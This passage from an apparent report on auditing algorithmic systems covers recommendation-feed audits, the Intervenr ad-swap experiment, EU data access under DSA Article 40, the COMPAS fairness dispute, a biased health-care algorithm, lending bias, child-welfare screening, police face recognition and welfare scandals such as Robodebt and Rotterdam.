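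An audit's results may also depend on the device. Earlier audits mainly used TikTok's website, so *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a method for auditing the phone app.

Even an account that passes every check watches only what the researchers tell it to watch. A well-known 2020 study of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations between videos and charted possible routes to the far right. A 2023 study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues analyzed browsing data that 1,181 Americans had agreed to share. A small group, most of whom already held strong racial or gender resentments, accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them. These findings are compatible because a route can exist without many people taking it, but an auditor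 who relied on simulated users alone could badly overestimate how many do.

Records from real users make causes harder to establish. Someone who sees mostly conservative posts may have chosen to follow conservatives, and volunteers who share their data may differ from other users. Platforms have fuller records but rarely release them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news app using logs of ordinary use, but only authorised staff can see the raw logs, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

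Both kinds of findings can also go out of date quickly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) lists short-lived results and low reproducibility among the weaknesses of current platform audits.

### Auditing the user's response

The audits of job ads measured who saw the ads, but not how the ads affected those people. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) argue that auditors should study both the platform and its users, because a platform changes its users while it adapts to them. They define a sociotechnical audit as an audit of the algorithm combined with an experiment on its users.

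As an example, the researchers tested whether people respond better to ads chosen for them. They built a browser extension, Intervenr, that could record the ads on any website and replace them with others. They recruited US adults who used Chrome on a computer, selecting people to balance the sample by race and sex. Of the 402 who installed the extension, 244 completed the two-week study.

In the first week, participants browsed as usual while the Intervenr extension recorded their ads. They then rated some of their own ads and some of a randomly chosen partner's. In the second week, the extension replaced each participant's ads with the partner's, and participants answered a second survey. The replacement ads were realistic because advertisers had shown them to someone, but they had not been chosen for the person who now saw them. Participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 ads, so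 the surveys were much more informative than the clicks.

Participants liked the swapped ads less. On a seven-point scale, their average interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74, and their rating of how well the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Interest fell more among women (1.34 points) than men (0.93), and more among black participants than white participants. The researchers warn that simply abolishing targeting might be worse for people whom generic advertising tends to ignore.

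Participants also seemed to get used to their partner's ads. Between the two surveys, their interest in those ads rose by about 17 per cent, and their sense that the ads represented them rose by about 18 per cent. Their ratings of their own ads barely changed. Lam and colleagues infer that much of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from repetition.

An audit of the algorithm alone would have found that people prefer the ads chosen for them, and auditors might have concluded that targeting gives people what they want. But if exposure creates part of that preference, the preference is a weaker argument for targeting and for collecting the personal data that targeting depends on.

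The evidence that people adapted is much weaker than the evidence that they disliked the swap. In the main statistical model, the two weeks differed significantly only in whether people recognised an ad, and the researchers examined the direction of the other changes afterwards. No group kept its own ads for both weeks, so something else may have caused the changes between the surveys. At the end, participants still rated their partner's ads well below their own. They had probably also kept seeing their usual ads on their phones, where Intervenr couldn't swap them. Lam and colleagues suggest that future studies last four weeks or more.

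### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers two ways to request data that platforms would otherwise keep to themselves. These are separate from the audits that platforms must commission under Article 37. Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. For internal data, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers".

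To qualify, researchers must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, among other conditions. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that they may apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the platform is established makes the decision. For TikTok, that is the Irish regulator. If the deciding regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform can ask for amendments. Mediation may follow, and a platform in Ireland may be able to appeal, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

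The second route opened in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained any data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests.

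DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, submitted on the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator replied nearly four months later, on 19 February 2026, and rejected the application on five of seven points. Among other things, it found that the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests.

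## Statistical audits of real decisions

Courts, hospitals and lenders use AI systems that outsiders usually can't query or watch. To audit one, an auditor needs records of real people's scores, the decisions that followed and what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid. She can then compare groups. If, among people with the same credit score, half of the men and a third of the women defaulted, the score overstates women's risk relative to men's.

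Unlike most controlled tests, records like these show how a system worked in real use, but the auditor can't control the inputs.

### How auditors get the records

Public-records laws give access to some government data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains that the news organisation studied a criminal risk score in Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong public-records laws. ProPublica filed a request and received two years of scores.

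Those laws rarely apply to private companies, but some share data with researchers by agreement, though they may withhold part of it. One US online lender gave academics 79,251 loan records but withheld the risk score it had calculated for each borrower.

An auditor under contract may learn a lot about a system but be unable to publish any of it. Between 2019 and 2020, the audit firm Eticas examined a child-welfare system in Latin America that uses 280 variables from seven government sources to score 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never published. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country.

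Courts can also order disclosure. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups challenged the city's face-recognition system for finding fugitives, and in 2022 they obtained technical examinations of it. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, these documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law allowed searches only for people on it. Litigation does not always secure access, however. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which grades the access that legal challenges gave to algorithms for government benefits, records full access in cases from Idaho and Arkansas but none in an Indiana case that failed. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links government records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get any access. It published its method and its human rights findings instead.

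### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will commit another crime. Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent.

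The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They had two years of information on 7,214 people, and the table shows the results for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
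| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk, among those arrested again | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value: arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

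Northpointe replied that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race" (quoted in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020). The last row of ProPublica's own table largely supports this claim, since 63 and 59 per cent are close.

### Why both sides had their numbers right

The two sides had measured different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures are connected:

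FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

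Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 0.17. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

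This proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect tool cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result around the same time. In Broward County the measured base rates were 51 and 39 per cent, so Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting COMPAS.

The formula doesn't determine which measure should differ between groups. Chouldechova sets out three options: unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates, or unequal PPV, so that a flag implies a different chance of reoffending in each group. In Broward County, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. Chouldechova prefers unequal PPV in at least some cases, and notes that separate cut-offs for each group would achieve it. But two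 defendants with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race.

The case for equal false positive rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose judges gave everyone rated low risk no jail time and everyone else ten months. With ProPublica's rates, a black defendant who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.1 months more, on average, than a white defendant who also would not have reoffended (10 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)). If being flagged led to help with housing or work instead, the same gap might not count as a harm.

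*Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One problem is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested 500 more people from the first group in the example, all of them harmless and all rated low risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 200/500 to 200/1,000, even though nobody already in the group would be treated any better. The rate is therefore weak evidence that anyone's score is wrong, though it's a reasonable measure of who is harmed by mistakes.

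Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk rating, and 1.7 times the odds after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

COMPAS also fell short of Northpointe's own standard when ProPublica compared men and women. Among people rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of men and 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

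### Tracing a harm to the proxy label

ProPublica had scores and outcomes but could not see how the model produced the scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on much more information and is the clearest case in which auditors traced a harm to its cause. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

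A large teaching hospital gave the researchers records on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs. They also knew which quantity the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis.

They first compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic referral, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney function among black patients.

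To measure the effect on access to care, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Inaccurate predictions for black patients could produce such a gap, so the researchers checked the model's predictions against the actual cost of patients' care, which it was built to predict. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, for instance, care later cost $35,541 a year for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

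The fault therefore had to lie in how cost related to illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on black patients than on white patients. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly would underestimate how ill black patients were. The study couldn't establish why spending was lower, but it suggests possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

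The researchers then tested this diagnosis by training three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the proxy label, the quantity each model predicted.

| Proxy label | Black share of the highest-risk 3 per cent |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Since only the label differed, it must have caused the change. The 26.7 per cent figure is also a better guide than 46.5 per cent to what a new label might achieve, because the earlier simulation removed the whole gap in illness at the cut-off.

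The records also showed how much doctors corrected the scores. Patients' own doctors decided whether to enrol those who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, so the doctors' review made very little difference.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess of illness among black patients over white patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found that a statistical method could identify the least biased of these labels from only 1,024 patient records. The method can only choose among the labels it is given, so a company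 that records only costs has no alternatives to compare.

### Loans and competing ideas of fairness

More recently, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined personal loans made in 2019 by the lender that withheld its risk scores. Software set the price of every loan. The paper compared profits across groups rather than interest rates alone, since a group may pay higher rates simply because its members default more often. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to every group should earn about the same profit.

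Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Lenders had charged black borrowers too little interest for their actual risk, and women too much.

Coots and colleagues looked for innocent explanations for the gaps. A lender might accept lower returns from safer customers, but black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the lender had aimed for higher returns from them. Those groups might also have shopped around more carefully, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they requested.

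Coots and colleagues then suspected the risk model. They didn't have it, so they built a substitute from the same financial data, also without race or sex. The substitute underestimated how often black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The lender's real prices showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones, and women less often than men. This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the lender's own model was at fault. Coots and colleagues could not determine why it was inaccurate for these groups, but the permitted data may omit something relevant, such as help from family in hard times.

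Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors. It would also have cut approvals of black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while approvals of women would have risen by 1.5 points. US law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way. In this case, a lender apparently could not both ignore these traits and charge people with equal risk the same price. As with COMPAS, the audit can measure how each choice would affect each group, but it can't determine which choice is right.

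### What the records leave out

An auditor sees later outcomes only for some people. The lender learned whether an applicant would repay only if it gave her a loan, so an auditor could not tell from its records which rejected applicants would have been good borrowers. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, treat the rest fairly and still pass their test. Courts create the same problem when they detain people. ProPublica excluded time in custody from some of its analyses, but nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. A lender could fill part of the gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

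Incomplete records can also prevent an auditor from finding a cause. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and send shortlists to employers. She analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786, just under the four-fifths mark. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data.

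The platform's owner kept the matching rules secret. Agency staff did not record their search terms or their reasons for choosing candidates, and the agency had no list of the people the platform had left out. Galdón-Clavell could therefore establish that the disparities existed, but not how much the software and the staff each contributed to them. The agency also did not systematically find out whom employers hired.

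Records can also reproduce past bias. COMPAS is meant to predict crime, but ProPublica could count only arrests. Many offenders never appear in the data, because police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one and 60 per cent in the other. The measured reoffending rates would be 40 and 30 per cent, and an auditor would mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour. This weakens both ProPublica's criticism and Northpointe's defence, because they relied on the same arrests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a more basic version of the problem in the child-welfare audit, where the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty.

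Auditors also make mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's data set had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed. The first is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend and the second only from people who did, so including too many reoffenders hardly affects either. The base rates and positive predictive values were less reliable.

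Finally, the records may not show who belongs to which group. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of entries gave no gender, so the true impact ratio could be higher or lower than 0.786. American lenders are not allowed to ask applicants for personal loans about their race, so the lender in the Coots study used a standard method to estimate it from applicants' names and where they lived. Earlier research suggests that such estimates can make racial gaps look considerably smaller than they are.

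### Fair scores and wrong objectives

A system can pass every comparison between groups and still have the wrong objective. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the objective. The paper calls this "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. Its main example is the health algorithm, which predicted its target well but had been given the wrong target.

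That example is also part of the reply, because an audit exposed the wrong objective. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness as well as cost to test whether the label served the programme's stated purpose. Other auditors can do the same if the organisation has stated a purpose and someone has recorded a better measure of it than the label.

Statistics are much less help when people dispute a system's purpose. A court declared the Buenos Aires system unconstitutional, and equal error rates across racial groups would not have made it lawful to search for people who were not on the fugitive list. No adjustment to COMPAS could settle whether a court should detain someone for a crime he has not committed.

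Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to answer four further questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add these to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews rather than create a new agency. The questions seem a sensible addition to group comparisons but not a replacement for them, since finding out who benefits and who bears the errors requires the same statistics. Whoever pays for the audit may not want the other three questions answered. In Barcelona, funding conditions restricted Galdón-Clavell to bias and fairness, although her preliminary review had also identified possible risks in privacy and governance.

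## Field studies and case investigations of how harms arise

Barcelona's employment agency recorded which candidates reached a shortlist, but not how staff had searched for them. A researcher could have found out by sitting beside the staff for a few days. Researchers can use observation and interviews to learn how people use a score at work, and workshops to learn what the score means to the people it describes. Memos, emails and court files can show who knew about a problem and when.

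### Allegheny County's screening score

By 2021, 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The best-known tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool gives county staff a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate the family. The score is based on county records, such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public mental health services.

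*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the county's screening tool. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. Above a certain score, the default was to investigate, and only a supervisor could override it. Supervisors overrode the default for 21 per cent of the children it applied to.

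The researchers compared the workers' decisions up to May 2018 with a simulation in which the county investigated every child who scored 15 or more. After the county sent them better data, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated in the simulation.

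| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) | Gap in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The actual racial gap in investigations was 7 points, slightly smaller than before the county adopted the tool. An auditor who tested only the model would have found a gap of about 18 points and might have told the county that the software was causing it to investigate black families far more often. Examining only the final decisions would have missed how much the result depended on workers' freedom to disagree with the tool. If the county removed that freedom to save money, as some critics fear it might, the gap could more than double.

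A cut-off of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

### Why the workers disagreed with the score

The researchers visited the office in July 2021 to find out how the workers had narrowed the gap. They observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, who talked through their decisions as they made them.

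Most of the staff thought the tool overestimated risk for families with long government records and underestimated it for families without them. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance see private therapists, whose notes never reach the county. Black families in the area tend to have more contact with public agencies, so a worker who discounts a long record will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. A supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers considered race because they believed that people report black families too readily.

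Staff also noticed that the score did not reflect the allegation itself. In one case the researchers watched, the score was 20, the maximum, because the family had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. In another, the score was only 11, but a caseworker recommended an investigation after considering an allegation of drug use along with the children's ages, a truancy case and their untreated dental problems.

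These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions they were meant to explain, and by then the county had a new version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the figures on race before asking how they made fair decisions, which encourages staff to describe their decisions favorably. Until December 2017, a technical fault had given staff wrong scores for some reports. The analysis used corrected scores, so it sometimes counted workers as disagreeing with scores they had never seen.

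The new data reversed the study's findings on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 points more often than the workers, but with the new data it was right 2 points less often. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. The definition of a correct decision is also doubtful, because it depends partly on whether a child later entered foster care, and an investigation makes that more likely.

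### Compared with what?

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied what changed when staff began to see the tool's score. The county never meant the tool to work alone, and they call the comparison with an unsupervised algorithm "purely theoretical". Before staff saw the score, reports about black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, nearly half.

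A tool that would widen the gap on its own can therefore narrow it when staff use it. Most of the reduction came from the highest-scoring reports, which were investigated by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that this default led to investigations of high-risk white families whom staff would otherwise have left alone. If the interviews are accurate, staff also kept discounting high scores that they thought reflected only a long public record.

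The size of the effect is less certain. In the table above, the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the county introduced the tool, although those figures count children rather than reports and cover fewer years. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county. The data are not public. The improvement also had a drawback, because more investigations of the highest-scoring families ended without a child being removed.

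Results from one county may not hold in another. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment elsewhere in the United States in which showing workers a score also reduced racial disparities. But the reduction was mainly among low-risk children, and only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's cases were black. Results may also depend on the staff's experience. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, newer call screeners followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without them. In an office with high turnover, workers could correct the scores less often as senior staff leave, even if the software stays the same.

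### Asking the families

Unlike the studies above, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports what families think of such algorithms. The researchers held workshops with 83 people, including employees of child-welfare agencies, service providers and families who had dealt with the agencies. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the agencies, an objection that a more accurate model would not remove. The researchers recommend more transparency and better communication.

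The talk *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they considered it a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and they opposed any mention of a statistical tool when offering help. An auditor who tested only the model behind such an offer could miss that the wording might drive mothers away.

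Birhane and colleagues class these workshops as an ecosystem audit. Under their own independence condition, however, the study would be a weak audit of the Allegheny tool, because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were among its five authors. In seven workshops for a later study, *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), 35 affected people and workers were asked what they thought of such tools and what they would want instead. Participants worried that the tools repeated existing problems in child welfare, and some of the alternatives they proposed used little or no technology. Neither study used a random sample, so the two can show which objections exist but not how common they are.

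### A scorecard for police face recognition

Outside auditors can also investigate an organisation that won't give them access by checking what it has published against a list of questions. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) did this for police use of face recognition in England and Wales. She drew the questions from case law, regulators' guidance and consultation with academics, campaigners and police organisations.

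| Part of the audit | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Legal standards | Are there clear limits on whom the police can put on a watchlist? |
| Technical reliability | Did the police publish the software's performance for different groups before using it? |
| Human decision-making | Does a published evaluation show that officers check matches reliably? |
| Expertise and oversight | Can an ethics committee veto the project? |

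Each answer scores 1 for yes or 0 for no, with no partial credit. If the public can't find the answer, the score is 0.

Radiya-Dixit applied the questions to three deployments: South Wales Police's live cameras from 2017 to 2019, ten trials by London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2019, and a phone app that South Wales officers tried in 2021 and 2022. All three failed to meet what she considers minimum ethical and legal standards. South Wales Police had used live cameras at a peaceful protest. The Metropolitan Police had published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its trials, and no demographic breakdown of the resulting arrests.

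The audit also criticises how police forces report errors. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is only 7 in 10,000, or 0.07 per cent, but the precision is 30 per cent, because just three of the ten people officers might stop are on the watchlist. An officer deciding whether to trust a match needs to know the precision, although an innocent person in the crowd may care most about the false positive rate.

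A police force can fail a question even if it meets the standard, because a missing answer counts as a no and the force may not have published the evidence. This rule is reasonable for a test of public accountability, but it means a low score doesn't prove anyone was harmed. One of the three results was nearly certain in advance, because the Court of Appeal had ruled the South Wales live trials unlawful in 2020 and Radiya-Dixit used that judgment to write many of the questions.

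The government has since accepted part of the criticism. Ministers promised in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), to introduce independent tests for bias, a law limiting live face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. These are still plans, because the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says only that the government "intends to introduce" the legislation. The November announcement does not mention any new redress for people whom the police wrongly stop, one of the gaps the audit found.

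The Home Office also cites a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests in six months. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

### From a match to an arrest

The case of Robert Williams, a black man from the Detroit area, shows how a false match can pass several human checks. Kashmir Hill reconstructed it in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (*New York Times*, 2020). In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth $3,800, from a Detroit shop. Five months later, a state police examiner searched a database of photographs using a still from the shop's security video, and the results included Williams's driving licence photograph. The report to the detectives carried a warning in capital letters that the match was neither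 a positive identification nor grounds for an arrest.

Detectives then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's, and she picked him out. She had seen the thief only in the same video. The police used her identification to get a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the picture of the thief next to his face, the detectives could see that it showed someone else.

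The police nominally had two pieces of evidence, the software's match and the witness's choice from the line-up, but the second depended on the first. The software searches a large collection of photos for the people who look most like the thief, so an innocent person it selects will usually resemble him. A witness who compares six faces with a blurred video is then likely to choose the same person. The line-up turned a lead into an identification while adding almost no independent evidence.

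Testing the software could have measured how often it produces false matches, but only the case file shows why nobody caught this one. The file also points to a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one without other evidence.

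### Robodebt and Rotterdam, link by link

Investigators have reconstructed harms on a much larger scale in welfare systems. Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid benefits. Its software used no machine learning and did little more than division. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and question officials under oath, reported on the scheme in 2023.

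Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual income figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a woman claimed benefits while out of work for half the year, then earned $26,000 in the other half. The calculation assigns her earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to owe money.

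Until 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a system that often labelled immigrants as fraudsters. Journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They could run the model on their own computers, altering one fact about a person at a time to see how the score changed.

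The table sets out both cases by the eight points at which harm can enter a sociotechnical system.

| Point | Robodebt | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Recover old overpayments to save money | Find people who receive welfare they are not entitled to |
| Data | Yearly income from the tax office | 315 facts about each person, some based on caseworkers' impressions |
| Proxy label | Average income in place of actual fortnightly income | Rule-breaking found in past investigations, including honest mistakes |
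| Model | Division, which assumes steady pay | Higher scores for women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch |
| Decision threshold | The department pursued far more mismatches than its staff could once check | The city investigated people with the highest scores |
| Human use | Staff largely stopped asking employers for pay records | Investigators questioned people about their private lives and finances |
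| Organisational policy | Recipients had to disprove the debt | The city ranked people for years before suspending the model |
| Complaint or appeal | Officials carried on after losing cases at a tribunal | People could not tell that an algorithm had selected them |

The two investigations are strongest on different questions. The Rotterdam journalists could measure how each fact changed a score, but they relied on interviews to learn how investigators treated people, which a model file doesn't record. The Australian commission had little to discover about the calculation, which any accountant could have checked. It mainly established what officials had known.

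Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not make clear that the scheme relied on averaging or needed a change in the law. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal or change the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the same opinion in a draft, and officials never had the draft finalised. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019, and the following year it announced refunds of $721 million on about 470,000 debts.

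No test of the software would have uncovered this sequence of events. An auditor could have proved in 2015 that the averages were wrong for anyone with irregular work, but the department already had good reason to know that.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how policy can worsen the harm from a model. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose benefit claims for checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But families went bankrupt mainly because the authority read the law strictly. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. Removing nationality from the model might have changed which families it selected, but the repayment rule would still have ruined them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the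 government resigned the next month.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, follows Amsterdam's attempt to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics and left out sex and nationality. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, hired outside experts to check it and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients.

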